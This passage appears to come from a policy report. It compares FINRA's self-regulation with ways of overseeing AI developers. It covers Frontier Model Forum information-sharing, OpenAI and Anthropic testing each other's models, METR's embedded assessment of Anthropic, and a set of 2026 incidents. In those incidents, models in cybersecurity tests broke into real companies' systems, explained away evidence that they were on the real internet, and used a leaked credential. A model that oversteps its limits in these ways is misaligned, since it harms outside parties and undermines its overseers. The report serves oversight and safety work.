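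The SEC did have authority over advisers and still missed Madoff's fraud. Its inspector general found that SEC examiners had never checked his trades against an independent source, and that doing so would probably have shown he had made them up (SEC 2009). Public ownership would therefore not have fixed FINRA's main weakness, which was that its routine examinations relied almost entirely on what firms told examiners.

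Bowsher and his three colleagues were public members of FINRA's board, and their lawyers interviewed only FINRA staff. Their report was still blunt. They recommended a special fraud unit, faster warnings to senior managers, and one system where examiners could find every complaint about a firm. They also wanted FINRA to check firms' data against outside sources such as banks and auditors, and to share more information with the SEC.

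They thought FINRA should ask Congress for authority over investment advisers too. Of their recommendations, this one deserves the most caution because it would have made FINRA more powerful, but the gap in its authority was real. Congress has not closed that gap, although more than half of FINRA's registered salespeople are now also registered with investment advisers, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*.

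An AI body could easily have a similar gap. If its authority covered only publicly released models, an evaluator might ignore warnings about a more dangerous model that a developer was using internally. The body would also need a way to check that the records a developer handed over were complete.

### Alpine Securities and the limits on private power

In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington restricted FINRA's power to expel a firm. The case concerned Alpine Securities, a brokerage that dealt in very cheap shares. FINRA accused it of charging customers $5,000 a month to keep an account and of taking their securities. A hearing panel put the harm at $54.5 million and ordered Alpine's expulsion (Anderson 2024, *FINRA Likely To Amend Expulsion Practices In Wake Of D.C. Circuit Ruling*).

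Alpine appealed within FINRA. In 2023 FINRA opened a faster proceeding to expel Alpine immediately, alleging that the firm had disobeyed a cease-and-desist order. Alpine sued, and in July the D.C. Circuit halted the proceeding while it considered the case (*Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, 2023).

Brokers had made similar complaints before and usually lost. FINRA's standard defence was that it was a private organisation with voluntary members. Carlton Fields' *Against All Odds Alpine Wins Important Injunction* compares expulsion, on this argument, to losing your place at a country club for cheating at poker. Expulsion from FINRA is more serious, though, because an expelled broker can't legally carry on its business.

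That difference was central to the court's decision. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help the government regulate only if a government agency supervises it and keeps the final say. Firms must by law belong to FINRA to do business, so FINRA was in effect deciding who could work in the industry. The SEC could review an expulsion only after it had taken effect, and by then the firm might have lost its customers and closed.

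All three judges agreed that Alpine was likely to win on this point. According to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024), the court barred FINRA from putting any expulsion of Alpine into effect until the SEC had reviewed it. Judge Millett, who wrote for the majority, let the proceeding continue. But Judge Walker would have stopped it, because he thought FINRA was exercising the government's power when it investigated, prosecuted and judged a firm.

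The decision was preliminary and did not take away FINRA's power to write rules, examine firms or fine them. FINRA said it could adapt. Alpine asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and FINRA and the federal government opposed the request. The Court refused it in June 2025 (U.S. Supreme Court (2025), *Alpine Securities Corporation, Petitioner v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, et al*). FINRA still expels firms. In June 2026, it expelled a New York brokerage that it accused of trading excessively in customers' accounts to earn money for itself (Perera (2026), *FINRA Expels NY Firm, Bars Founders Over Churning Scheme*).

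Other challenges have followed. In October 2026, a broker asked the Supreme Court to consider whether FINRA may impose fines through its own disciplinary system (Corso, 2026, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*). Another broker, Frank Black, is contesting more than $70,000 in penalties before a different appeals court. He spent ten years in proceedings at FINRA and the SEC before any court heard his case, including four years waiting for the SEC's first decision on his appeal. This account comes from the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which supports Black and wants courts to end FINRA's enforcement powers (*NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime*, 2026).

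Judges may have less sympathy for complaints about delay alone. The SEC took ten years to rule on Lek Securities' appeal against penalties from the New York Stock Exchange, another self-regulator, according to New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA to D.C. Circuit* (2026). At a hearing in October 2026, the appeals court in Washington seemed to doubt that the delay had harmed the firm, as Foretek (2026) reported in *DC Circ. Doubts SEC Delay Harmed Lek Securities*.

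Delay would be a serious problem in AI, where a model can be out of date within months. If Congress gave a private body the power to block a model's release, then under the reasoning in Alpine, a government agency would probably have to be able to review the decision before it irreparably harmed the developer. If the review took four years, either the developer would lose its model's whole commercial life or the public would be exposed to a model that the evaluators thought dangerous. The agency would need enough technical staff to decide within days or weeks.

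A body that gets its power only from a contract with developers would largely avoid this constitutional problem. But a developer could refuse to sign, or leave when the contract expired.

### FINRA without the law behind it

If Congress made FINRA membership voluntary again, FINRA's penalties would weaken first. A firm would pay a fine only if leaving cost it more. For example, a broker that gained $10 million in extra business from membership would resign rather than pay a $26 million fine like Robinhood's. FINRA would have to keep its fines low or lose the members it most needed to punish. It could also lose access to firms with something to hide, because they could leave before the examiners arrived.

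The SEC could still act against a firm that left FINRA, which would make leaving less attractive. Without the SEC, FINRA would have little to threaten anyone with.

| | FINRA today | If members could leave | If the SEC were gone too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a firm's records | A firm that refuses can lose its business | A firm can refuse and leave, but the SEC can still investigate | A firm can refuse and leave |
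| Penalties | Fines, suspension and exclusion from the industry | Fines no larger than membership is worth, plus whatever the SEC imposes | Fines no larger than membership is worth |
| Who can correct FINRA | The SEC, courts and Congress | The SEC, courts and Congress | Mostly its own members |

Keeping compulsory membership and removing only the SEC would be worse in some ways. Established brokers could write rules that made it hard for new competitors to join, and no regulator could overrule them. The arrangement would also be very hard to defend in court after Alpine.

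Without either, FINRA could still write rules, train examiners and inspect firms that consented. It could also charge fees based on firm size and assign its own examiners, so that no firm picked or paid its examiner. AI developers could copy this part of FINRA without any new law, but like any voluntary code, it would have little force unless customers or insurers insisted on membership.

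## What AI developers share through the Frontier Model Forum

AI developers already have a private body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes advice on safety practices, pays for research, and runs a confidential channel through which members can warn each other about dangers in their models. Unlike FINRA, it has no power to inspect members, demand documents or impose fines.

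Members' fees fund the Frontier Model Forum, and a board of members' representatives oversees it, according to its *Our mission*. It has the tax status of an American trade association but does not lobby. At the launch, the founders also planned an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds, according to its *Our purpose*. The Forum now lists only its executive director and the members' board as running it. If the Forum did its job badly, the people best placed to correct it would work for the firms whose information it handles.

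Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, told a House subcommittee in June that it had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He listed the same six members. They do not include xAI, which makes the Grok models, or any Chinese developer.

### What members agreed to share

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about the most serious risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

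- Vulnerabilities are flaws that make a model unsafe or insecure. A member might report a jailbreak, which is a way of wording a request so that the model answers something it should refuse.
- Threats are attempts to get into a model or tamper with it. A member might report the internet addresses that a group used when it tried to steal a model.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale. A member might report that its new model can carry out a cyberattack without human help.

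Only members may receive this information, and they may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses. If Google reports a jailbreak, for example, Meta may try it on its own model and train the model to resist it, but may not use the report to make its chatbot more attractive to users. The rule is hard to enforce because engineers who learn how a rival's model fails also learn something about how it works.

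The agreement leaves out many people who could use a warning, including other developers, independent evaluators and the companies that build products on the models. It also leaves out everyday harms, such as bad medical advice, unless they fit one of the three categories. In its announcement and later updates, the Forum describes no deadline for sending reports, no penalty for failing to send them, and no rule like the one in the two-firm example, under which a firm that sends no reports gets none.

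### What the Forum says has happened

Before the agreement, the Forum had helped notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models.

The Frontier Model Forum reported in a February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, details of security flaws, and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the material to write guidance on requests that could serve either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May it added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms.

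These claims are encouraging, but outsiders cannot check them. The Forum has not given the number of reports in either account, or said how many of the six members sent one. It has not described any flaw that one member fixed because another warned it. After the collision in Washington, federal investigators could count the pilots' reports of close calls in the airlines' shared data. An investigator would probably need a court order or a subpoena from Congress to do the same with the Forum's records.

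Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a collection of working jailbreaks would be very useful to criminals. But the Forum could publish the total number of reports and the typical time to a fix without helping attackers or revealing which member sent what. Those figures would at least show whether members use the channel every week or only a few times a year.

The best-documented exchange is about distillation, in which a company questions a rival's model millions of times and trains its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than building a comparable model from scratch. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors that distilled their models in violation of their terms of service. The report relied on unnamed sources. OpenAI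 confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

Distillation is a safety problem because the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. American officials estimate that it also costs the developers billions of dollars in profit each year, according to an unnamed person in the same report. The members were warning each other about an outsider who was costing them all money, as banks do when they share warnings about fraudsters. This shows that the channel works when sharing is in everyone's interest, but it doesn't show that a member would use it to admit an embarrassing fault in its own model. Even this exchange carries some legal risk, and Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what competition law allows.

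The Forum wants to try sharing information with developers that are not members and is exploring how to share it with governments. Adding members would help warnings reach more of the industry, but each new member could also leak them.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May brief, the Forum complained that people confuse three jobs. This table shows how the jobs differ and adds an example in the last row.

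| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | All the time, preferably before anything goes wrong | After a serious event, by a deadline | As soon as someone discovers the event |
| Who is involved | Developers, researchers and governments tell each other | A developer tells a public authority | A developer works with those affected and with outside experts |
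| Purpose | To help others avoid the problem | To let the authority see what is going wrong | To stop the damage and repair it |
| If a model attacks a real company during a test | Warn other developers to check their own tests | Tell the authority what happened | Stop the test and contact the company |

The Forum worries that badly designed rules for reporting to government could discourage developers from sharing information with each other. If a developer that tells its rivals about a near-miss must automatically report it to the government too, it may tell nobody. The Forum therefore wants compulsory reports only for clearly defined, serious events, and would leave near-misses to voluntary channels. It also warns that very short deadlines produce unreliable reports, because the developer has not yet worked out what went wrong. The authority that receives a report may also have nobody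 who can act on it.

These are reasonable points, and the airlines' experience supports the one about near-misses. But the Forum's members would have to file the compulsory reports, so they have an interest in keeping the list short. The airlines' system keeps reports confidential, but the public benefits in return because the regulator helps to run it and can see whether hazards are building up. If AI developers shared near-misses only among themselves, no public authority would see a pattern until there was a serious incident.

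### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Competing developers can also test each other's models without an intermediary. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models to keep them from interfering with the tests. All six models were already public, so this was not a pre-deployment evaluation. The tests did not include GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model.

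Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as its own models overall. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were too willing to help with harmful requests in simulated conversations. Every model tested from either company except o3 sometimes flattered users or agreed with them when it should not have.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at resisting users' attempts to override instructions from the business running them, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions designed to catch models making things up, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's models answered more often but also got more answers wrong.

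Both companies published findings favorable to the other, which makes the results more believable. A rival also knows where to look, because it has had to solve the same problems. But each company used tests it had developed on its own models, so differences between their scores could partly reflect the choice of test. Both also had a reason to be polite, because either could have stopped cooperating at any time and each knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models.

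Direct testing also takes more work as the group grows. For each of six developers to test the other five, they would need 30 separate arrangements, each with its own contract and secrets to protect. If they all used the same outside evaluator, they would need only six. This is one reason several developers hire the same few specialists. In 2026, a mistake by one of those specialists affected the developers who relied on it.

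### The break-ins of 2026

During cybersecurity tests in 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into the systems of real companies. In most of the tests, the model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a contractor in Tel Aviv, ran all the tests that led to break-ins at outside companies. The table also includes a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which models took unauthorised actions on the real internet.

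| Developer | Tester | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (one incident) | Irregular | January | August, from its own records | 9 September |
| Anthropic (three incidents) | Irregular | From April | 24 July, from its own records | 30 July |
| Google | Irregular | May | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September |
| OpenAI | Irregular | Unclear | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
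| Meta | Irregular | Unclear | Late July, from Irregular | By 7 August |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | UK institute | 25–28 July | 3 August (OpenAI) | 4 August |

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its own tests and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's response. Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July and stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day after finding signs of trouble. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. On 27 July it told Irregular and the companies its models had attacked. The two companies it could reach had not noticed anything.

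Irregular contacted OpenAI two days later. OpenAI (2026) reported that its model had broken into a real website that happened to share the fictional target's name. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor* reports that Meta also heard from Irregular, and that it promised to publish a full account once it had established the facts.

The public learned about Google's case later than the others. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular had told the developers concerned in late July. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August a spokesperson for Irregular declined to say whether the mistake had affected any other clients. Irregular must therefore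 have known about Google when it declined to answer. Constantin dates all the break-ins to May, but Anthropic's began earlier.

Anthropic's first search also missed a case. While collecting records for METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic found a set of tests it had wrongly left out. One of them contained a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Infosecurity Magazine dates the announcement to 9 September. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found no other case as serious.

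The UK institute's incident had a different cause. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, but had not told them exactly how they were allowed to use it. OpenAI reported that the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, including two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that another developer's model had left in public view. The institute noticed the problem within three days of starting the test and contained it about an hour later, but took another six days to tell OpenAI.

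### How one mistake reached four developers

Irregular was founded in 2023 and had roughly 45 employees in August 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. It builds simulated networks, tests models' hacking skills on them and reports to the developer how dangerous those skills are. The company writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it often has only 48 to 72 hours to do this.

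One of Irregular's exercises tested whether a model could help a dishonest employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and checked that no real business used it, but they missed a little-known website with that name. The simulation was also connected to the internet, although the models were told in their instructions that it was not. Irregular ran this exercise on models from several clients. In a few runs, a model broke into the real website.

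Anthropic and OpenAI both blamed a misunderstanding or faulty settings in the test environment. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open. A developer testing its own models might have made the same mistake, but it would have affected only those models. Because several developers had hired Irregular, the mistake affected all of them, and none could see that it was happening to the others.

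Irregular traces the problem to a single exercise, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. Anthropic says each of the first three incidents came from a different exercise and only one involved the coincidence of names. The open connection was probably the wider problem. A developer that received a warning and checked only for coincidences of names would have missed most of Anthropic's incidents.

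The two companies also disagree about what the break-ins show about the models. Irregular thinks they show nothing notable, because the website was so poorly protected that most advanced models could have broken into it. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in its models. By September, it had concluded instead that its models had explained away strong evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their task recklessly. In Anthropic's simulation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

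Anthropic's later finding is more useful to other developers. They can fix a faulty connection in an afternoon, but if their models have the same tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence, the next faulty connection could cause another break-in. Anthropic qualifies its figures because a model may behave differently in a simulation.

A shared contractor should be the first to notice a rare problem, because it sees records from several developers. Irregular reports that the break-ins happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and Irregular ran 5,000 simulations for each of four developers, one developer's records would have about a 39 percent chance of containing at least one break-in, while Irregular's 20,000 records would have an 86 percent chance. Somebody would still have to find it in the records. A real attack is easy to overlook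 because these exercises are full of simulated ones, and many of the break-ins came hundreds of steps into a run. Anthropic generally checked only a sample of its records from these tests.

The contractor can spread a remedy in the same way. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a new set of practices:

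- Tests should have no internet access by default, and the tester should confirm this before each evaluation.
- The tester should check that the model can actually complete the task, because a model that cannot reach its target may look for another one.
- Instructions should tell the model what it must not do, such as use the internet, instead of telling it that the internet is unavailable.
- A monitor should watch each test as it runs, alert a human and stop the test if the model goes outside its limits.

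An evaluator that adopts these practices for Anthropic could easily use them for its other clients. Irregular has promised a public paper on safe testing, which would also help developers that are not its clients.

### Whether a warning arrived in time

Warnings passed quickly between developers in July. OpenAI's public announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its records within two days. Anthropic told Irregular about the open connection, and Irregular told OpenAI. Within eight days of its announcement, OpenAI had learned of a break-in by one of its own models.

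No public evidence shows that the Forum played any part in this, although all four developers are members. Anthropic learned about the danger from a public announcement, and the other three learned about their own cases from the contractor. Members may have discussed the incidents privately through the Forum, but the initial accounts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular do not mention the Forum.

One reason may be the wording of the agreement. A simulation with an open internet connection is not a flaw in a model or an attempt to steal one. A member could report the break-in as a capability of concern, since it shows that a model can attack real systems. But the most urgent message for other developers was to check their contractor's settings, and it is unclear whether the agreement covers that. The Forum could resolve this by adding a fourth category for accidents during testing.

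No known warning prevented the break-ins that can be dated. Those involving Anthropic's and Google's models happened between January and May or soon afterwards, and nobody seems to have noticed them until July. If Anthropic had noticed the January break-in immediately and told Irregular, Irregular could have closed the connection before Google's model used it in May. The failure to notice was a bigger problem than any reluctance to share information, and a better channel between developers would not have solved it.

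The July warnings may still have prevented later incidents. Irregular switched off the faulty exercise, and Anthropic paused all outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models until the new practices were in place. Anthropic found the three incidents on a Friday but did not tell Irregular until Monday, so another developer could have run the same exercise over the weekend. A rule requiring members to tell a shared contractor about such a fault within hours would prevent that delay.

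Irregular behaved much like a private intermediary here, though nobody had appointed it as one. It alone knew which clients had used the exercise, and it told OpenAI about related incidents at other developers. But it served the clients who paid it, and it waited to give its own account until all the relevant clients had commented publicly, "out of respect for their respective processes". Clients would expect such discretion from a contractor, but the public, including businesses that might have been attacked, had no similar claim on Irregular.

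### A central office for flaw reports

In March 2025, the same month as the Forum's agreement, 34 researchers from 24 organisations proposed a flaw-reporting system that would not depend on membership. Longpre and Appel summarise the plan in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The plan is based on the idea that a flaw in one AI system often exists in similar ones. An independent researcher who finds a jailbreak may report it to one developer and leave the rest exposed, or tell nobody for fear of a lawsuit.

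Under the plan, anyone who found a flaw would fill in a standard form. It would identify the system and the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the company policy that the model had broken. If the flaw was a bad answer, they would also record how often it appeared, because a jailbreak that works half the time is more urgent than one that works once in a thousand attempts.

The form would go to a Disclosure Coordination Center, whose staff would work out who needed to see the report. Recipients could include the developer, its competitors, companies that supply the training data, businesses that have built products on the model, and government agencies. The center would tell the public after a delay that gave these organisations time to respond. Its staff could set the length of the delay for a sensitive flaw and would handle requests for more time.

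Developers would also have to change their rules. Many terms of service forbid the automated probing that researchers need to do. Longpre and Appel want developers to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules (a legal "safe harbour"). Developers would also accept anonymous reports, and some would pay rewards for flaws. Existing reward schemes often cover only security flaws, so a researcher who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous mental health advice may get nothing.

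The center would reach many more people than the Forum does. A report's source would be easier to hide among so many possible senders, but more people would also see each report before anyone had fixed the flaw. A jailbreak can also be harder to fix than an ordinary software bug, because a developer may block one wording and find that a slightly different one still works. The center's staff would therefore often have to decide whether to publish a flaw that was only partly fixed.

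The center would not have discovered the break-ins any sooner, since nobody outside Irregular and the developers could see the test records. Irregular could have sent a report only if its contracts with the developers allowed it. Even then, the center could not have forced Irregular's clients to stop testing. Its main power would have been to publish. If Irregular had filed a report in late July and the center had set a 30-day limit, the public would have heard about Google's break-ins by the end of August, about three weeks before Google confirmed them.

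## METR's assessment inside Anthropic

Evaluators normally work outside a developer and see only what it sends them, which is one reason nobody else spotted the break-ins in the 2026 test records. An embedded evaluator's staff work inside the developer, where they can read internal documents, use internal tools and talk to employees.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave this kind of access to six people from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR was already at the company for a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it published the results on 5 November. The study gives an early idea of how much an outsider can learn with such access and how much of that they can make public.

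### Amodei's proposal and the bank examiners

In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators and urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He named METR as a suitable evaluator, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, published by ETV Bharat (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI said he also supported independent evaluators with employee-like access. A promise to slow down means little if outsiders cannot check whether a company is keeping it, and most of the evidence is inside the companies.

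UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October and compared it to regulators permanently stationing inspectors in the largest banks. Resident inspectors can see how a bank works on an ordinary day and depend less on documents that managers have prepared for a visit. But Anthropic invited METR, while bank inspectors work for a government agency and banks cannot turn them away.

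### What METR may see and publish

The six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the problem of making models behave as intended.

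Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the withheld information. These terms are the most generous of the three tiers in a system Anthropic is still developing.

| | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Enough for a narrow investigation | More information | Similar to an employee's |
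| Publication | Only with Anthropic's approval | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | Similar to the second tier |
| Can the evaluator publicly challenge redactions? | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Known evaluators | SecureBio | None named | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company assessed the dangers of its own models. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. This is a reasonable way to build trust, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable during the review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face, though both arrangements are at an early stage.

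METR got better terms than Anthropic had first wanted to give evaluators. Reuters reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. An evaluator may need to disclose what a company regards as a trade secret in order to explain a risk, so careful drafting alone cannot prevent this conflict.

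On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed its own conditions for such work. It wanted developers to let evaluators interview staff in private and publish their assessments promptly, with openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms largely meet the condition on openness, and METR said in a statement quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that its report would describe the limits of its work. The other two conditions are harder to judge. Encouraging employees to talk to METR does not guarantee that their managers will never learn what they said. Neither Reuters nor UA.News mentions a deadline for publication, and a finding about a model may be of little use once the company has replaced it.

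It is also unclear how narrow the redactions will be. UA.News says Anthropic may remove customer data, privileged information and architecture from a report, but Reuters says METR cannot see any of the three. If Reuters is right, METR's reports would rarely contain this information, and any important redactions would concern something else.

METR's right to object publicly to redactions should discourage Anthropic from making ones it would be embarrassed to defend. But if the two disagree, nobody else can read the missing passage and decide who is right. Embedded evaluation has no equivalent of a judge who reads a disputed document in private before ruling on whether to release it.

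### Is Anthropic getting faster?

METR's November study examined how much AI was helping Anthropic build better AI, which no outsider could measure by testing a finished model. If AI helps a developer build better AI, and the better AI helps even more, dangerous abilities could appear faster than anyone can prepare for them. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists this measurement as one of three exercises METR offers to developers. The other two would examine whether a developer's training hides signs of bad behaviour in its models, and whether its AI agents could do serious harm inside the company without being caught.

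METR's assessment lasted from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff, equivalent to two and a half people working full-time, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They also had scores for models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October.

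METR concluded that, on "well-specified tasks", where a computer can easily check the answer, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an index that Anthropic adapted from one made by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, and Anthropic's models now gain points on it about 1.9 times as fast as before.

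| Estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

A figure of 1.1 times would mean almost no acceleration, so the result depends partly on METR's choices. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team, although METR as a whole stood by the estimate that the rate had doubled.

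METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI itself accounted for most of it, perhaps 80 percent, but was very uncertain about that number. On the simplest reading, if the speed of progress has gone from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic's speed would be about 1.2 without it.

Anthropic's employees thought AI was helping them much more than this. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast. If AI does half the work of a 12-month project 12 times faster, but the other half, such as waiting for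 experiments to finish, takes as long as before, the project still takes six and a half months, which is only about 1.8 times as fast.

METR also saw no convincing evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. It had changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and warned that it might have missed something. AI was not yet making very important independent contributions to training new models, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs of this.

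The measurement could be wrong in either direction. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR cautioned that progress might be slower on messy tasks that are hard to grade. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But if AI takes over more of the research, a measurement of the past year could underestimate future progress.

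### What the private risk report said

METR's access was most useful for comparing Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR also read, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up of more than two was plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

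METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was therefore accurate, but a reader would probably have assumed a number well below two. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative and that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Outsiders could not have discovered this by testing Anthropic's models, even with unlimited time.

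METR published this criticism in a companion piece to its November study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

METR had been tougher on the previous risk report, from February. In that report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, relying partly on a survey of its own employees. METR (2026) objected in May that the survey was too small, that its questions were too crude, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but said it would probably have rejected it based on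 the report alone. Anthropic prepared changes to the report in response. METR published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended that people read the original.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages in the autumn. News stories said that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence from the public version, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) confirms this in its opening lines: "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and could also say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them.

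For this study, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, so the redactions do not show that it broke its October promise to keep redactions narrow. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, said the study had begun well before the embedded-evaluator scheme and was separate from it. METR's first assessment under the October terms would be a better test of that promise.

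Readers can check some of METR's work, but not the most interesting part. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which shows some of what is missing. Readers can also test the models that Anthropic has released. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published two weeks later, presents evidence about such models. If Anthropic eventually releases the three internal models, outsiders can see whether their scores fit METR's trend.

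The internal models did not change the estimate much. Anthropic had already reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got 1.9 partly because it had newer data. But outsiders have no similar way to check why progress sped up or what might slow it down. METR based those conclusions largely on internal evidence, and another group of experts might plausibly have interpreted much of the redacted evidence differently. METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

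McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. The second reason is a good one, because if Anthropic has found a way to double its speed, a public explanation could help other developers do the same. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing evidence Anthropic would have removed for safety alone.

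Anthropic could address both concerns by showing the full report to a government institute or a second evaluator, which could then say publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. This would be similar to the back-checks in Gujarat, where engineering colleges repeated a sample of the auditors' readings. The additional organisation might leak the report, but that is a smaller risk than publishing it.

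### How independent METR is

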